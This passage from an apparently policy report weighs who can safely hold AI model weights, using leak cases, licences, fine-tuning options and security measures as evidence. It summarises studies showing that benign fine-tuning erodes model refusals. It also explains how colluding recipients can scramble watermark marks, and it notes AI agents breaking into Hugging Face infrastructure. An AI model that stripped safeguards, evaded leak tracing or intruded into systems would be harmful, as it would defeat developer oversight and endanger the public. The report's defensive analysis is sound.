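The order mentions "access" but not weights, so a developer could satisfy it by hosting the model. Officials and a developer could also agree to transfer the weights, and the protections the order requires for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property would suit a transfer. There is no public record of a transfer under the order.

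The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme "voluntary in form" but says it sets up significant structures for government review. The government also applied pressure outside the scheme that month. On 12 June it used an export control order to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

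Later in June, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI had presented its plans and the model's capabilities to officials before the launch, according to a Reuters report published by TechCentral. Officials learn less from a presentation than from running their own tests. Both cases involved hosted models, which the government could restrict only because the companies still controlled access.

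The White House planned in August to exempt American open-weight models from testing before release. These are the models for which such testing matters most, and for which officials could most easily confirm, with a hash, that the public received what the government had tested.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

The best-documented case of a closed model running on a government's own computer is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory. In January 2025, it announced that OpenAI would install one of its latest reasoning models on Venado, the laboratory's newest supercomputer. In August, the laboratory reported that Venado was running o3, after moving to a classified network earlier that year (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes the deployment as joint work with Microsoft,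 for researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

For the model to run on Venado's processors, its weights have to be on the machine in some form. It is unclear whether laboratory staff can read and copy them, which would make this a controlled download, or whether OpenAI and Microsoft keep them sealed, which would be closer to weights sealed on the recipient's premises. Either way, OpenAI was willing to place a leading closed model on a state computer outside its own data centres.

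Los Alamos wanted the model for national security research, not to supervise OpenAI. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that the computers involved process nuclear weapons testing data. The laboratory had also helped OpenAI assess the reasoning abilities of o1, an earlier model, according to insideHPC's *Los Alamos and OpenAI Partner on National Security* (2025).

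This precedent weakens any claim that weights cannot be delivered to a secure site. It is a poor precedent for oversight, though, because a laboratory that wants a company's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered a version of testing at the developer's site. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

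Evaluators based inside a company could learn things that a visiting team would miss. With enough access, they could watch a model change during training, calculate the hash of the final file and check that engineers load the same file onto the public servers. They could also examine models that the company uses internally and does not plan to release. This would solve part of the problem of verifying hosted models while keeping the weights inside the company.

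Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions that would suit such an arrangement. The company could give evaluators accounts that expire automatically, limit each person's access to what the job requires, and keep sensitive documents in a review room. This takes up employees' time, so the paper also recommends a dedicated member of staff to coordinate the work. However, if the company applied the limits too strictly, the evaluators would see only what it had decided to show them.

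Embedded evaluators are not a supervisory authority, and the pledges give them no legal power to stop a release. Their independence depends on who pays them and who can dismiss them. The Code of Practice defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An organisation that earned most of its income from one AI company would struggle to meet that definition, even if its staff were scrupulous. The pledges would be more useful to the public if evaluators could report a serious problem to an authority without the company's permission.

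### Staff, secrecy and theft

An authority that receives weights needs the same costly machines and skilled engineers as a research laboratory. The Code suggests that evaluators should have a doctorate or equivalent experience, have developed a widely used evaluation method, or have three years of relevant work experience. AI companies want to hire the same people. Testing at the developer's site or through a hosted service at least avoids the cost of the machines. The Commission can specify how fast this access must be.

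The Commission can also appoint outside experts. Its July rules require it to consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer, or with any other AI provider, in the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but some of the most experienced evaluators work for several AI companies. Excluding all of them would leave the Commission with far fewer experts to choose from.

Authorities, like developers, have secrets to protect, because a developer that learned an authority's test questions could train its next model to pass the test. Signatories to the Code promise not to store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, and the Commission can require a provider to disable logging that would record the Commission's access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, also look for safeguards that protect evaluators as well as the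 developer's data.

Disabling the logs also makes it harder for a developer to notice an evaluator stealing weights or misusing the model. The authority could keep its own logs and show them to the developer only if there were signs of theft. The developer would then have to trust the authority, as the authority has to trust the developer in most of the other arrangements.

Secret tests make an authority's decisions hard to challenge. The NSA's benchmark is classified, although the order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers. When the government acted against Anthropic in June, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the decision had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to an Associated Press report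 published by WPXI. The government may have had evidence he had not seen, which outsiders could not judge.

An authority would also have to guard its copy at least as well as the developer guards the original. Signatories to the Code must register every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the files and restrict physical access. The typical non-state attacker described in the Code is a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. An authority that collected several companies' best models in one building would attract foreign intelligence services with far larger budgets. If its staff worked at each company's site instead, no single break-in could expose all the models.

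### When the government wants the model

A government that supervises AI may also want powerful models for its military and intelligence agencies. The NSA helps design the American review scheme and decides which models qualify for it, and its work could benefit from a model that finds unknown weaknesses in software. The order requires limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but the NSA helps write those limits.

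Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon shows why this matters. The Associated Press reported that the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk after it raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war, and that Anthropic sued. As long as Anthropic hosts its models, it can refuse uses it considers wrong. If the government held the weights for testing, it could retrain the model for those uses, and Anthropic might never find out.

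The Commission has no army or intelligence service of its own, and Article 78 requires it to delete data it no longer needs. But the article allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information, where necessary, with regulators in other countries that have agreed to protect it. A company that gave its weights to the Commission might therefore want a written assurance that the Commission would not pass them on.

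Testing at the developer's site avoids much of this problem, because the authority never has a copy of the weights that another part of the government could ask for. The company can also see who is using the model, unless the authority has required it to turn off logging.

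## What product developers gain from holding weights, and the misuse it allows

A company that builds a product on a model needs it every day for years, whereas a regulator needs it for a few weeks of testing and can do most of that work at the model developer's site. Hosted access is enough for many of these companies. The weights matter most to companies whose data cannot leave their premises or whose product has to work without a connection, and the makers of the leading closed models offer these companies very little. But product developers are also the hardest group to share weights with safely, because there are so many of them and they pass models on to their own customers.

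### Reasons to want a copy

Laws or contracts may bar a bank, hospital or defence contractor from sending its records to an outside server. An organisation with its own copy of the weights can run the model on the same machines that hold its records.

A company may also need to adapt the model more deeply than a host allows. Tse and colleagues cite languages with few speakers and specialised professional tasks, which the original developer may not find worth serving. They add that a hosted model is of little use in places without reliable internet access.

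A company that relies on a host can also lose access to its model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after releasing it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require faster retirement, but preview models may get only about two weeks. Governments can also interrupt access. In June, an American order led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone. In either case, a company with its own copy could keep running the model.

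Saving money is a weaker reason to hold the weights, except for heavy users. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model from Z.ai, takes up 801 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Running it requires eleven H100 processors, which cost about $275,000. With that price spread over three years, the processors, servers, electricity and staff might cost $150,000 a year in total. Most hosts of Kimi K3, a rival open model, charge $3 per million input tokens (Willison, 2026), so $150,000 would buy 50 billion input tokens a year. A hospital that processed 1,000 patient files a day, at 20,000 tokens each, would use only 7.3 billion and pay about $22,000. Output costs extra, but the hospital would still need a better reason than price to buy its own machines.

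### A hospital that wants to retrain a model

Suppose this hospital has ten years of patient notes that must stay on site. It wants to retrain a leading model on them to assign billing codes to each patient's stay and warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations.

A fine-tuning API would work well for assigning billing codes if the hospital could send its notes to another company. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a method in which the customer writes a grader, a program that scores each answer the model tries. Training then changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The hospital's grader could compare the model's codes with the ones its staff assigned. But the hospital would have to send the notes to OpenAI, and removing patients' names might not make them anonymous, since a description of a rare illness can identify someone.

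OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, so a hospital that is not already a customer cannot sign up. Existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. They can use the models they have already tuned only until OpenAI retires the underlying versions, because they cannot take the weights elsewhere. Tessl, a software company, reported that businesses could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's cloud and Claude through Amazon's.

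A private cloud copy of the model runs on machines that a cloud company reserves for one customer. The hospital's notes leave the building but do not pass through a service shared with other customers. The cloud company still controls the weights, so the hospital can retrain the model only if the service allows it. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. This would help a hospital whose main worry is losing the model, but not one that must keep its records on site.

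### Sealed weights as Google sells them

Google sells something close to sealed weights. In August 2025 it made Gemini generally available on customers' premises on "air-gapped" machines, which are cut off from outside networks, and offered a preview of a version that stays connected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic did not then support running their latest models on customers' premises, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*.

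For the connected version, the customer buys a server with eight Nvidia H200 processors in the configuration Google certifies, and a Google technician installs the software. The model runs in a protected part of the machine meant to keep the weights and the customer's prompts secret. The notes never leave the hospital's network, which solves the privacy problem.

However, it creates others. Google Cloud's *How it works* lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, cheap model from 2025 that is well behind the current leaders. The server also needs a constant connection to Google, and the model shuts down if that connection fails for more than 30 minutes. A hospital that disconnected its network during a cyberattack would lose the model when its staff were already short of working systems.

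It is also unclear whether the hospital could retrain the model. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes one interface for conversations and another for listing the available models, and neither trains models. NVIDIA, whose processors run the system, has said that the data customers use to fine-tune on-premises Gemini stays hidden, which implies that Google planned to offer fine-tuning in some form.

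The air-gapped version works without an internet connection, but its contract rules out half of what the hospital wants. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, last modified in April 2026, forbid customers from using the generative models "for clinical purposes". They allow scheduling, other administrative work and non-clinical research. The hospital could therefore use Gemini to assign billing codes but not to warn doctors about drugs. It also could not train a small model of its own on Gemini's answers, because the terms forbid using output to create or improve similar models.

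Under the same terms, customers can use these models only through Google's interfaces, on systems Google operates, and may not download any part of them. OpenAI moved in this direction in May 2026, when it announced a partnership with Dell to bring its coding tool Codex into companies' own computing environments (OpenAI, 2026). That does not require handing over a model's weights, since a tool can work on local files while the model stays on OpenAI's servers.

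### What a controlled download would add

A controlled download would let the hospital keep its notes on site and retrain the model for both jobs using any method its staff could manage.

Neither OpenAI's nor Google's documentation offers ordinary customers a readable copy of a leading closed model. The nearest case is OpenAI's installation of o3 at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory that can negotiate terms a hospital cannot. Replicated, a company that helps software makers deliver their products to customers' own machines, reports in its blog post *OpenAI and the future of self hosted software* that engineers carried the weights by hand into a building where phones are forbidden.

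| Option | Privacy of the notes | Customisation | Developer's remaining oversight | Available for a leading closed model in 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning API | The host receives them | The methods the host offers | It can screen the training data, monitor use and retire the model | Closed to new customers at OpenAI; Tessl reports that Gemini and Claude still have it |
| Private cloud copy | They leave the building but go to reserved machines | Whatever the cloud service includes | It can withdraw the model; the contract decides how much use it sees | By arrangement with OpenAI, for some retired models |
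| Sealed weights on site | They stay in the building | Prompts and documents; retraining is uncertain | It cannot read the prompts but can end the service | Yes, from Google, with an older model in the connected version |
| Controlled download | They stay in the building | Any method | It can enforce a contract if it learns of a breach | No general offer |

In practice, the hospital would probably download a public model. GLM-5.3 at 8 bits would fit in the roughly 1,100 gigabytes of memory on the eight-processor server that Google requires for Gemini, so the hospital would buy the same machine in either case. It could retrain GLM-5.3 by one of the lighter methods and use it for clinical work, subject to medical law. Staged disclosure would help the hospital only to the extent that the restricted model was better than the best public one.

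### A large group that passes models on

There are too many product developers for an AI company to get to know them all, as it could with fifty research laboratories. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* shows 410,074 downloads in a month. This overstates the number of users, since automated systems often download the same file repeatedly. But even if a company gave a restricted model to only one organisation for every hundred of those downloads, it would have to vet about 4,100 recipients.

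Many recipients also redistribute what they receive. The model card lists 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 and three fine-tuned ones, most of them made by people outside Z.ai. Under a controlled download, a contract could forbid this, but some products depend on it. An offline translation app, for example, has to put the weights on every customer's phone, and unless the phone blocks access to them, each customer then has a copy. A developer that wants the weights to stay with a chosen group can share them only with companies that run the model on their own servers, because those companies can keep the weights from their customers.

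A company that keeps the weights private can still give its customers much of the model's power. If it lets them fine-tune the model, one of them may train it to help with an attack. The model's original developer has no relationship with that customer and may never learn of the attack.

GLM-5.3 shows what a dishonest customer or employee could gain. Z.ai reports that the model completed 105 of 869 tasks in a test of exploiting software flaws under a two-hour limit, while the previous version completed 29. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* quotes a warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, so it also had a commercial interest in giving the warning.

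Cornelißen thinks the danger is smaller than it sounds, because anyone who can afford the hardware for GLM-5.3 could have paid $20 for hosted access to a model. But a host could close the attacker's account. Honest users can have the same reason as Hugging Face to run a model themselves. Cornelißen mentions a software maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own code.

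### Harmless retraining that weakens safeguards

A company can also damage a model's safeguards without meaning to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned two models on ordinary, harmless collections of instructions and answers, then tested how often each model complied with harmful requests. The rate rose from almost zero to about 16% for a small version of Llama 2, and from about 5% to more than 30% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

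A likely reason is that training a model on thousands of examples in which it always does what the user asks makes it more inclined to do so in general. Both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

Later work showed that some harmless examples weaken a model's safeguards much more than others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson looked for ordinary training examples that resembled harmful ones in how the model processed them. Fine-tuning a Llama 2 model on 100 of these made it comply with more than 70% of harmful requests, while 100 random examples left the rate below 20%. Many of the damaging examples were lists or mathematics questions, which a company reviewing its training data would have no reason to remove.

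Özcan and colleagues cite another study in which standard evaluations often failed to detect the damage. This is especially a problem for product developers, who usually test whether a model has become better at their task. The hospital would check the accuracy of its billing codes but might never test whether the retrained model would now explain how to poison someone.

The consequences of weakened refusals depend on who uses the product. A few hundred hospital employees with professional duties are unlikely to exploit them, but some of the millions of anonymous users of a public chatbot will. A company can reduce the damage by mixing examples of refusals into its training data, repeating the safety tests after each round of training and running a separate filter alongside the model.

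Retraining can weaken a model's safeguards even when the weights stay on the developer's servers. Qi and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. However, a developer that hosts its model can test every retrained version before it goes into use, while one that has handed over the weights has to rely on thousands of companies to do so.

Conversely, faults in the original model spread to every product built on it, and Tse and colleagues warn that many applications could fail together as a result. The developer could at least require companies by contract to install a corrected version, which it could not do if the model were public. Google's air-gapped terms already require customers who run its software themselves to install each new release within 30 days of notice. The hospital would find such a clause harder to follow with a retrained model, because it would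 have to repeat its training and medical tests on the corrected version.

### What a licence can do

With a licence, honest recipients know what they may do with the weights, and the model's developer has grounds to act against those who break the terms. The licence is useful only if the developer can discover a breach, identify who committed it and take them to court.

Z.ai wrote a new licence for GLM-5.3, whose weights it had held back for about two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. The licence lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune and sell the model, with one condition. A company must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model for any commercial purpose if it runs a "Model as a Service" business and, together with its affiliates, has had more than $10 billion of revenue in any 12 consecutive months. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes the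 condition in full.

A "Model as a Service" business lets other people run or fine-tune the model with real control over its inputs, settings or training data, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian IT firm noze. The definition excludes finished products in which the model powers particular features, and services that only pass requests to another host. A hospital could use GLM-5.3 without asking anyone, and so could a company that built the model into an accounting program.

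The clause covers the right activity, since a host that offers fine-tuning gives its customers much of what they could do with the weights. The revenue threshold is harder to justify on safety grounds. The few cloud companies above it already have large security teams, while a small host that ignores misuse needs no review. Checking large hosts first makes some sense because they reach more customers, but a malicious customer can use a small host or download the model directly.

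Brand and Lambert also criticise the drafting. The English text does not define "affiliates", while the Chinese text uses a term defined in Chinese law. Z.ai decides the scope and method of the review, within reason, so a cloud company cannot know in advance what it will have to show. The clause gives Z.ai some bargaining power over competitors many times its size, whether or not Z.ai intended this.

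Other Chinese developers have added conditions that look more commercial. Kimi K3's licence has a similar clause, but its threshold is $20 million, one five-hundredth of Z.ai's, and it requires a separate agreement with the developer, Moonshot, instead of a security review. MiniMax M3's licence requires an agreement above a revenue threshold and prohibits certain uses. Google and Meta, by contrast, have moved their open models to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the software for.

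Meta's earlier Llama licences prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta called any such use unauthorised, but it could not switch the model off and had little prospect of enforcing its licence against the Chinese army. Özcan and colleagues, who treat the military use as alleged, conclude that who can technically get the weights matters more than what the licence says.

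If Meta had controlled who could download the model under the same licence terms, it could have refused to send those researchers the file, and they would have needed a leak or a front company to get it. The extra protection would have come from checking recipients, because the licence would have been no easier to enforce.

### Identity checks and liability

Some hosts check who their customers are before offering the riskier kinds of access. When OpenAI launched reinforcement fine-tuning for its o4-mini model in 2025, it limited the service to verified organisations but let any paying customer use simpler fine-tuning on a smaller model, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*. An identity check makes it easier to find a customer after a breach, but it doesn't show whether the customer protects its systems well or knows who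 its own customers are.

A controlled download would need a contract that covers both. Google Cloud's air-gapped terms offer a template for the security part. The customer must limit access to a reasonable number of named staff who need it, keep the machines in secured rooms, log access and report any breach promptly. Google can suspend the service at once if the customer breaks these terms. A developer could copy these clauses into a contract for readable weights, but could then suspend use only by sending the recipient a letter telling it to stop.

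The threat of damages is a weaker deterrent for companies with little money. Suppose a contract sets a penalty of $5 million for passing on the weights, and the model's developer has a 10% chance of tracing a leak. A hospital with large assets would lose an average of $500,000 if it carelessly leaked them, which is a good reason to spend money on security. A start-up with $50,000 in the bank cannot lose more than that, so its average loss is at most $5,000. The developer could ask small companies for insurance or a deposit, but this would exclude some of the businesses that open weights are supposed to help.

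Liability to people harmed by a product is a separate matter. *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es by the founder of the widely used website-building system Drupal, argues that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant decision. The model's developer controls training, testing and release. The product builder decides which data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system records. On this view, the hospital would be responsible for letting a model change a prescription without a doctor's approval, and the developer would be responsible for concealing a fault it had found in testing.

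A hospital can prevent most accidents through the permissions it chooses for the model. Permissions protect less well against deliberate misuse, because a criminal who takes the weights from a product developer also chooses the permissions, and will not choose safe ones. The essay accepts that releasing the weights of a model that made catastrophic harm much easier could be the last moment anyone has meaningful control over it. It would let a government block the release if doing so would substantially reduce the danger.

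### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative test for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too, which is when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

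If a company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a third of 10^25 calculations for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document its own changes and training data, but does not have to redo the original developer's paperwork.

Very few product developers will come close to the substitute threshold for a model with systemic risk, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations. By a common estimate, training takes six calculations per weight for each token of data. If the hospital retrained all 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens of notes, it would use 6 × 405 billion × 1 billion, or about 2.4 × 10^21 calculations, roughly 1/1,400 of the threshold.

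The rule spares small companies requirements they could not meet, but the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Removing a model's refusals takes so little computing that someone who does it and uploads the result will normally stay far below the threshold. The rule will mostly apply to well-funded companies that train a model extensively to make it more capable.

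Under the AI Act, a company also becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts a general-purpose AI system to a use the Act classes as high-risk, even if it does no retraining. Software that advises on treatment can fall into this class when medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. The hospital might therefore take on a provider's duties by using the system for drug warnings, but probably not by using it for billing codes.

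## Whether weights shared with a few stay with a few

At least four times since 2022, somebody has leaked weights that a developer had shared with a restricted group, in one case within about a week. Outsiders found out each time because the leaker posted the files publicly. These cases show that restricted sharing can fail quickly. They don't show how often it fails, because a spy who stole a copy would keep the theft secret and a group that guards its copy well attracts no attention.

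### Meta's LLaMA

In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion weights, to academics and to people in government, civil society and industrial research laboratories. It approved applicants case by case and licensed the model for non-commercial research. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted a BitTorrent download of the files on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. At 16 bits per weight, the largest version is 130 gigabytes, which takes about three hours to download at 100 megabits a second.

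Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but stood by its approach. It appeared to be sending takedown requests, and a copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline after a copyright complaint, but CyberScoop found the model easily available through various torrents.

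Al-Sibai inferred in *Loose Lips* that the leaker was probably someone Meta had given early access. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a unique tracking code in the files, but nobody has confirmed this, and the magazine saw no sign that Meta had acted on it. There is no public record of Meta naming anyone.

U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta on 6 June to ask how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to stop the model from spreading. They also asked whether it had considered offering an API or a sandbox under its own control. The number of recipients is still not public, though Meta later mentioned more than 100,000 requests for access.

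In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, openly. Fortune (2023) reported that only companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a licence. It is unclear whether the leak influenced Meta's decision to release Llama 2 openly.

### Mistral's Miqu

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded an unfamiliar language model, miqu-1-70b, to Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat. Three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" in a post reproduced by TechBriefly (2024). He said Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2 so that the company could quickly start working with a few selected customers. He did not name the customer or say how many others had received the weights.

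Mensch described the leaked copy as quantised (Mistral had rounded the weights to save memory) and watermarked (it contained an identifying mark). The mark may have led Mistral to the customer, but Mensch did not say so. Mistral had only a few customers to consider, so it could also have found the source by asking them.

Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", but Mistral did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files. In the Hugging Face discussion that followed, *Might consider attribution*, one user observed that people had already converted the model back to a 16-bit format several times. Conversion makes a model easier to retrain but does not restore the detail lost in rounding.

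Mensch called Miqu an old model, which may explain his good humour. But The Decoder reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, in most early tests.

### Two image models and a hosted one

Stability AI, a British start-up, had a model leak before Meta did. In August 2022 it opened its image generator to researchers, with Hugging Face hosting the weights for those approved, according to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The model leaked on 4chan before the public release. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the leak to 17 August and says that users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the model. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, called the leak "unfortunate", according to Mind Matters (2022). The company had published the weights anyway by 23 August, according to Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion Gets Public Release*.

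The following year, Stability AI asked researchers who wanted a later model, SDXL 0.9, to apply with an academic email address, but that model reached torrent sites too. According to Civitai (2023), a site where people share image models, Stability AI let everyone download the weights on 9 July, then brought back the application form two days later but accepted every application.

Restricted hosted access can also fail. In April 2026, members of a private online group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. According to ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026), they guessed the model's online location, helped by information from a data breach at another company, Mercor. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the intrusion went beyond the contractor's systems. The intruders did not get a copy of the model's weights,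 so Anthropic, unlike Meta, could respond by closing the route they had used.

### How the risk grows with each recipient

Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of leaking the weights in a year, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* recipients keep the weights secure for the year is then 0.99^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^*n*.

| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak in two months | Chance in a year |
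| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.5% | 3% |
| 50 | 8% | 39% |
| 500 | 57% | 99% |

The chance of a leak depends on the number of recipients multiplied by how long they hold the weights. A leak becomes more likely than not at about 69 recipient-years, such as 69 recipients for one year or 23 for three years. A short stage can therefore include many more people at the same risk. But the risk continues to build until recipients delete their copies, and a developer cannot easily check that they have.

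Research access can grow well beyond fifty recipients. By July 2022, less than three months after announcing OPT-175B, Meta had approved 668 organisations in 49 countries, according to Meta (2022). It had received more than 4,500 requests and approved about one in seven.

An annual leak risk of 1% per recipient was probably too low for LLaMA. If Meta had approved 1,000 recipients on the first day, that risk would have given only an 18% chance of a leak within a week. With 500 recipients, each would have needed an annual risk of about 7% to give a 50% chance of a leak in the first week. This comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat, because people study LLaMA because it leaked. Still, it suggests that a university affiliation and a signed form don't justify assuming a risk as low as 1%.

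Recipients also differ in how well they protect the file. Suppose 49 of them each have a 0.1% annual risk of leaking it and one careless company has a 20% risk. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 24%. Without the careless company it would be 5%, so a developer could reduce the risk more by finding and excluding that company than by turning away half of the others.

The calculation also assumes that recipients' risks are independent, but they may all rely on the same software, cloud company or file host. If there is also a 5% chance each year that attackers discover a flaw exposing everyone's copy, the risk rises from 3% to 8% for three recipients, but only from 39% to 43% for fifty. Much of a small group's safety comes from having few points of failure, and a shared weakness removes part of that safety. Hugging Face, for instance, has controlled downloads for several developers,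 and AI agents broke into part of its infrastructure in July 2026.

### Stopping the file from leaving

A shared model is only as secure as its least secure copy. RAND, an American research institute, ranks protections for weights at five levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, according to the kind of attacker they should be able to stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
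3. criminal groups and insiders;
4. routine operations by the most capable states;
5. those states' highest-priority operations.

The European Code of Practice treats a ten-person team as a typical non-state attacker, and such a team fits the third level. If a developer protects its own copy to the fourth level and then sends the file to a laboratory at the second, a criminal group will attack the laboratory. The developer could require recipients to meet a minimum level, but few universities would meet a demanding one, because their research networks are meant for sharing files and students and visitors come and go.

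Limiting how fast a recipient's server can send data to the outside world is a simple way to make large models harder to steal. At one megabit a second, copying the 801 gigabytes of GLM-5.3 over the network would take 74 days, which leaves plenty of time to notice. The same connection can still send about 125,000 characters of text a second, enough for ordinary use by many people at once. An employee who can plug in a portable drive avoids the limit, so the machine also needs physical protection.

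Sealed processors are meant to protect the weights even from the owner of the machine. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form, and the recipient's processor sends back a signed report of the software it has loaded. If the developer approves the software, it sends the key, and the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. Google's on-premises version of Gemini uses this kind of protection.

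With this arrangement, the over-enthusiastic employee at Mistral's customer could have used the model but would have had no readable file to upload. A determined recipient is harder to stop, because it has the machine in its own building and can take it apart or tamper with its memory. If someone finds a flaw in a popular processor, any recipient using that processor could leak the weights, and machines cut off from outside networks may be slow to get the fix.

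Sealing also suits people who want to use a model much better than people who want to study it. Users can query the model through the approved software, but researchers allowed to run any code they like could print out the weights. The developer therefore has to list permitted operations in advance, as it would for a remote research service, which removes some of the reason for sending the weights.

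### Finding out who leaked it

An identifying mark can show which recipient's copy of the weights leaked, but it can't prevent the leak. To mark a copy, the developer chooses a secret set of positions in the weights and raises or lowers the value at each one by too little to affect the model's performance. Each recipient's copy gets a different pattern of changes. Ten positions give 2^10, or 1,024, patterns, enough to tell 1,000 copies apart if the marks are undamaged. In practice the developer would use many more positions, because rounding the weights or retraining the model can erase some of the changes.

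Two recipients could compare their copies to find the mark. If the patterns are random, the copies will differ at about half of the marked positions, and the pair can scramble those. The scrambled copy will still match each culprit's pattern at about three-quarters of the positions, while an innocent recipient's pattern will match at about half. With 1,000 positions, that is roughly 750 matches against 500, a difference far too large to be chance. The difference shrinks as more recipients pool their copies, and heavy retraining can reduce it further.

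Tse and colleagues describe two kinds of marks, patterns in the text a model generates and fingerprints that link a modified model to its source. They consider both harder to maintain when other people hold the weights than when the developer hosts the model. The Miqu leak shows that outsiders can learn little about whether a mark survived. One user asked whether the leaker had removed it by quantising the file, and another replied that the version Mistral sent its partners was already quantised.

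Even a perfect mark shows only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. If hackers steal a hospital's copy, the mark identifies the hospital. The developer also needs the leaked file to read the mark, so it won't detect a foreign intelligence service that steals a model and uses it in secret.

Marks deter leaks mainly by making the threat of punishment credible. A researcher who expects to lose a job or a career over a leak will be more careful with the file. A contract adds the threat of a lawsuit, which does not deter everyone. Stability AI's licence for SDXL 0.9 forbade recipients to distribute, publish or host the weights, but somebody still distributed them. Mistral knew which customer was responsible for the leak of its model, but there is no public record of a penalty.

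### Researchers, authorities and companies as holders

| Group | Likely number | Security | Why weights might escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety researchers | Dozens to hundreds | Uneven, with open networks and frequent changes of staff | A belief in open science, a favour to a colleague, carelessness |
| Supervisory authorities | A few | Potentially very high, on isolated or classified machines | Foreign spies, or another part of the same government |
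| Product developers | Potentially thousands | From a bank's to a start-up's | An employee's enthusiasm, money, a break-in by criminals |

The known leaks came from the larger groups. Miqu leaked from a customer, and LLaMA and the two Stability AI models leaked while their developers were sharing them mainly with researchers and testers. There is no public record of a leak from a supervisory authority, but this is weak evidence that authorities keep weights secure, because hardly any are known to have held a closed model's weights.

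Nobody seems to have leaked these models for money. People posted them for anyone to download for free, and other users thanked them. Background checks that look for criminal records or debts would probably miss such a leaker, who may be an able and well-liked engineer with strong views about openness. Limiting how many people at each organisation can read the file is a better defence, since one person was enough to leak Miqu.

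For an authority, the more serious danger is theft by another state. A secret theft would give the model to one capable adversary and leave everyone else unaware that they needed to prepare.

### Whether a leak is as bad as publication

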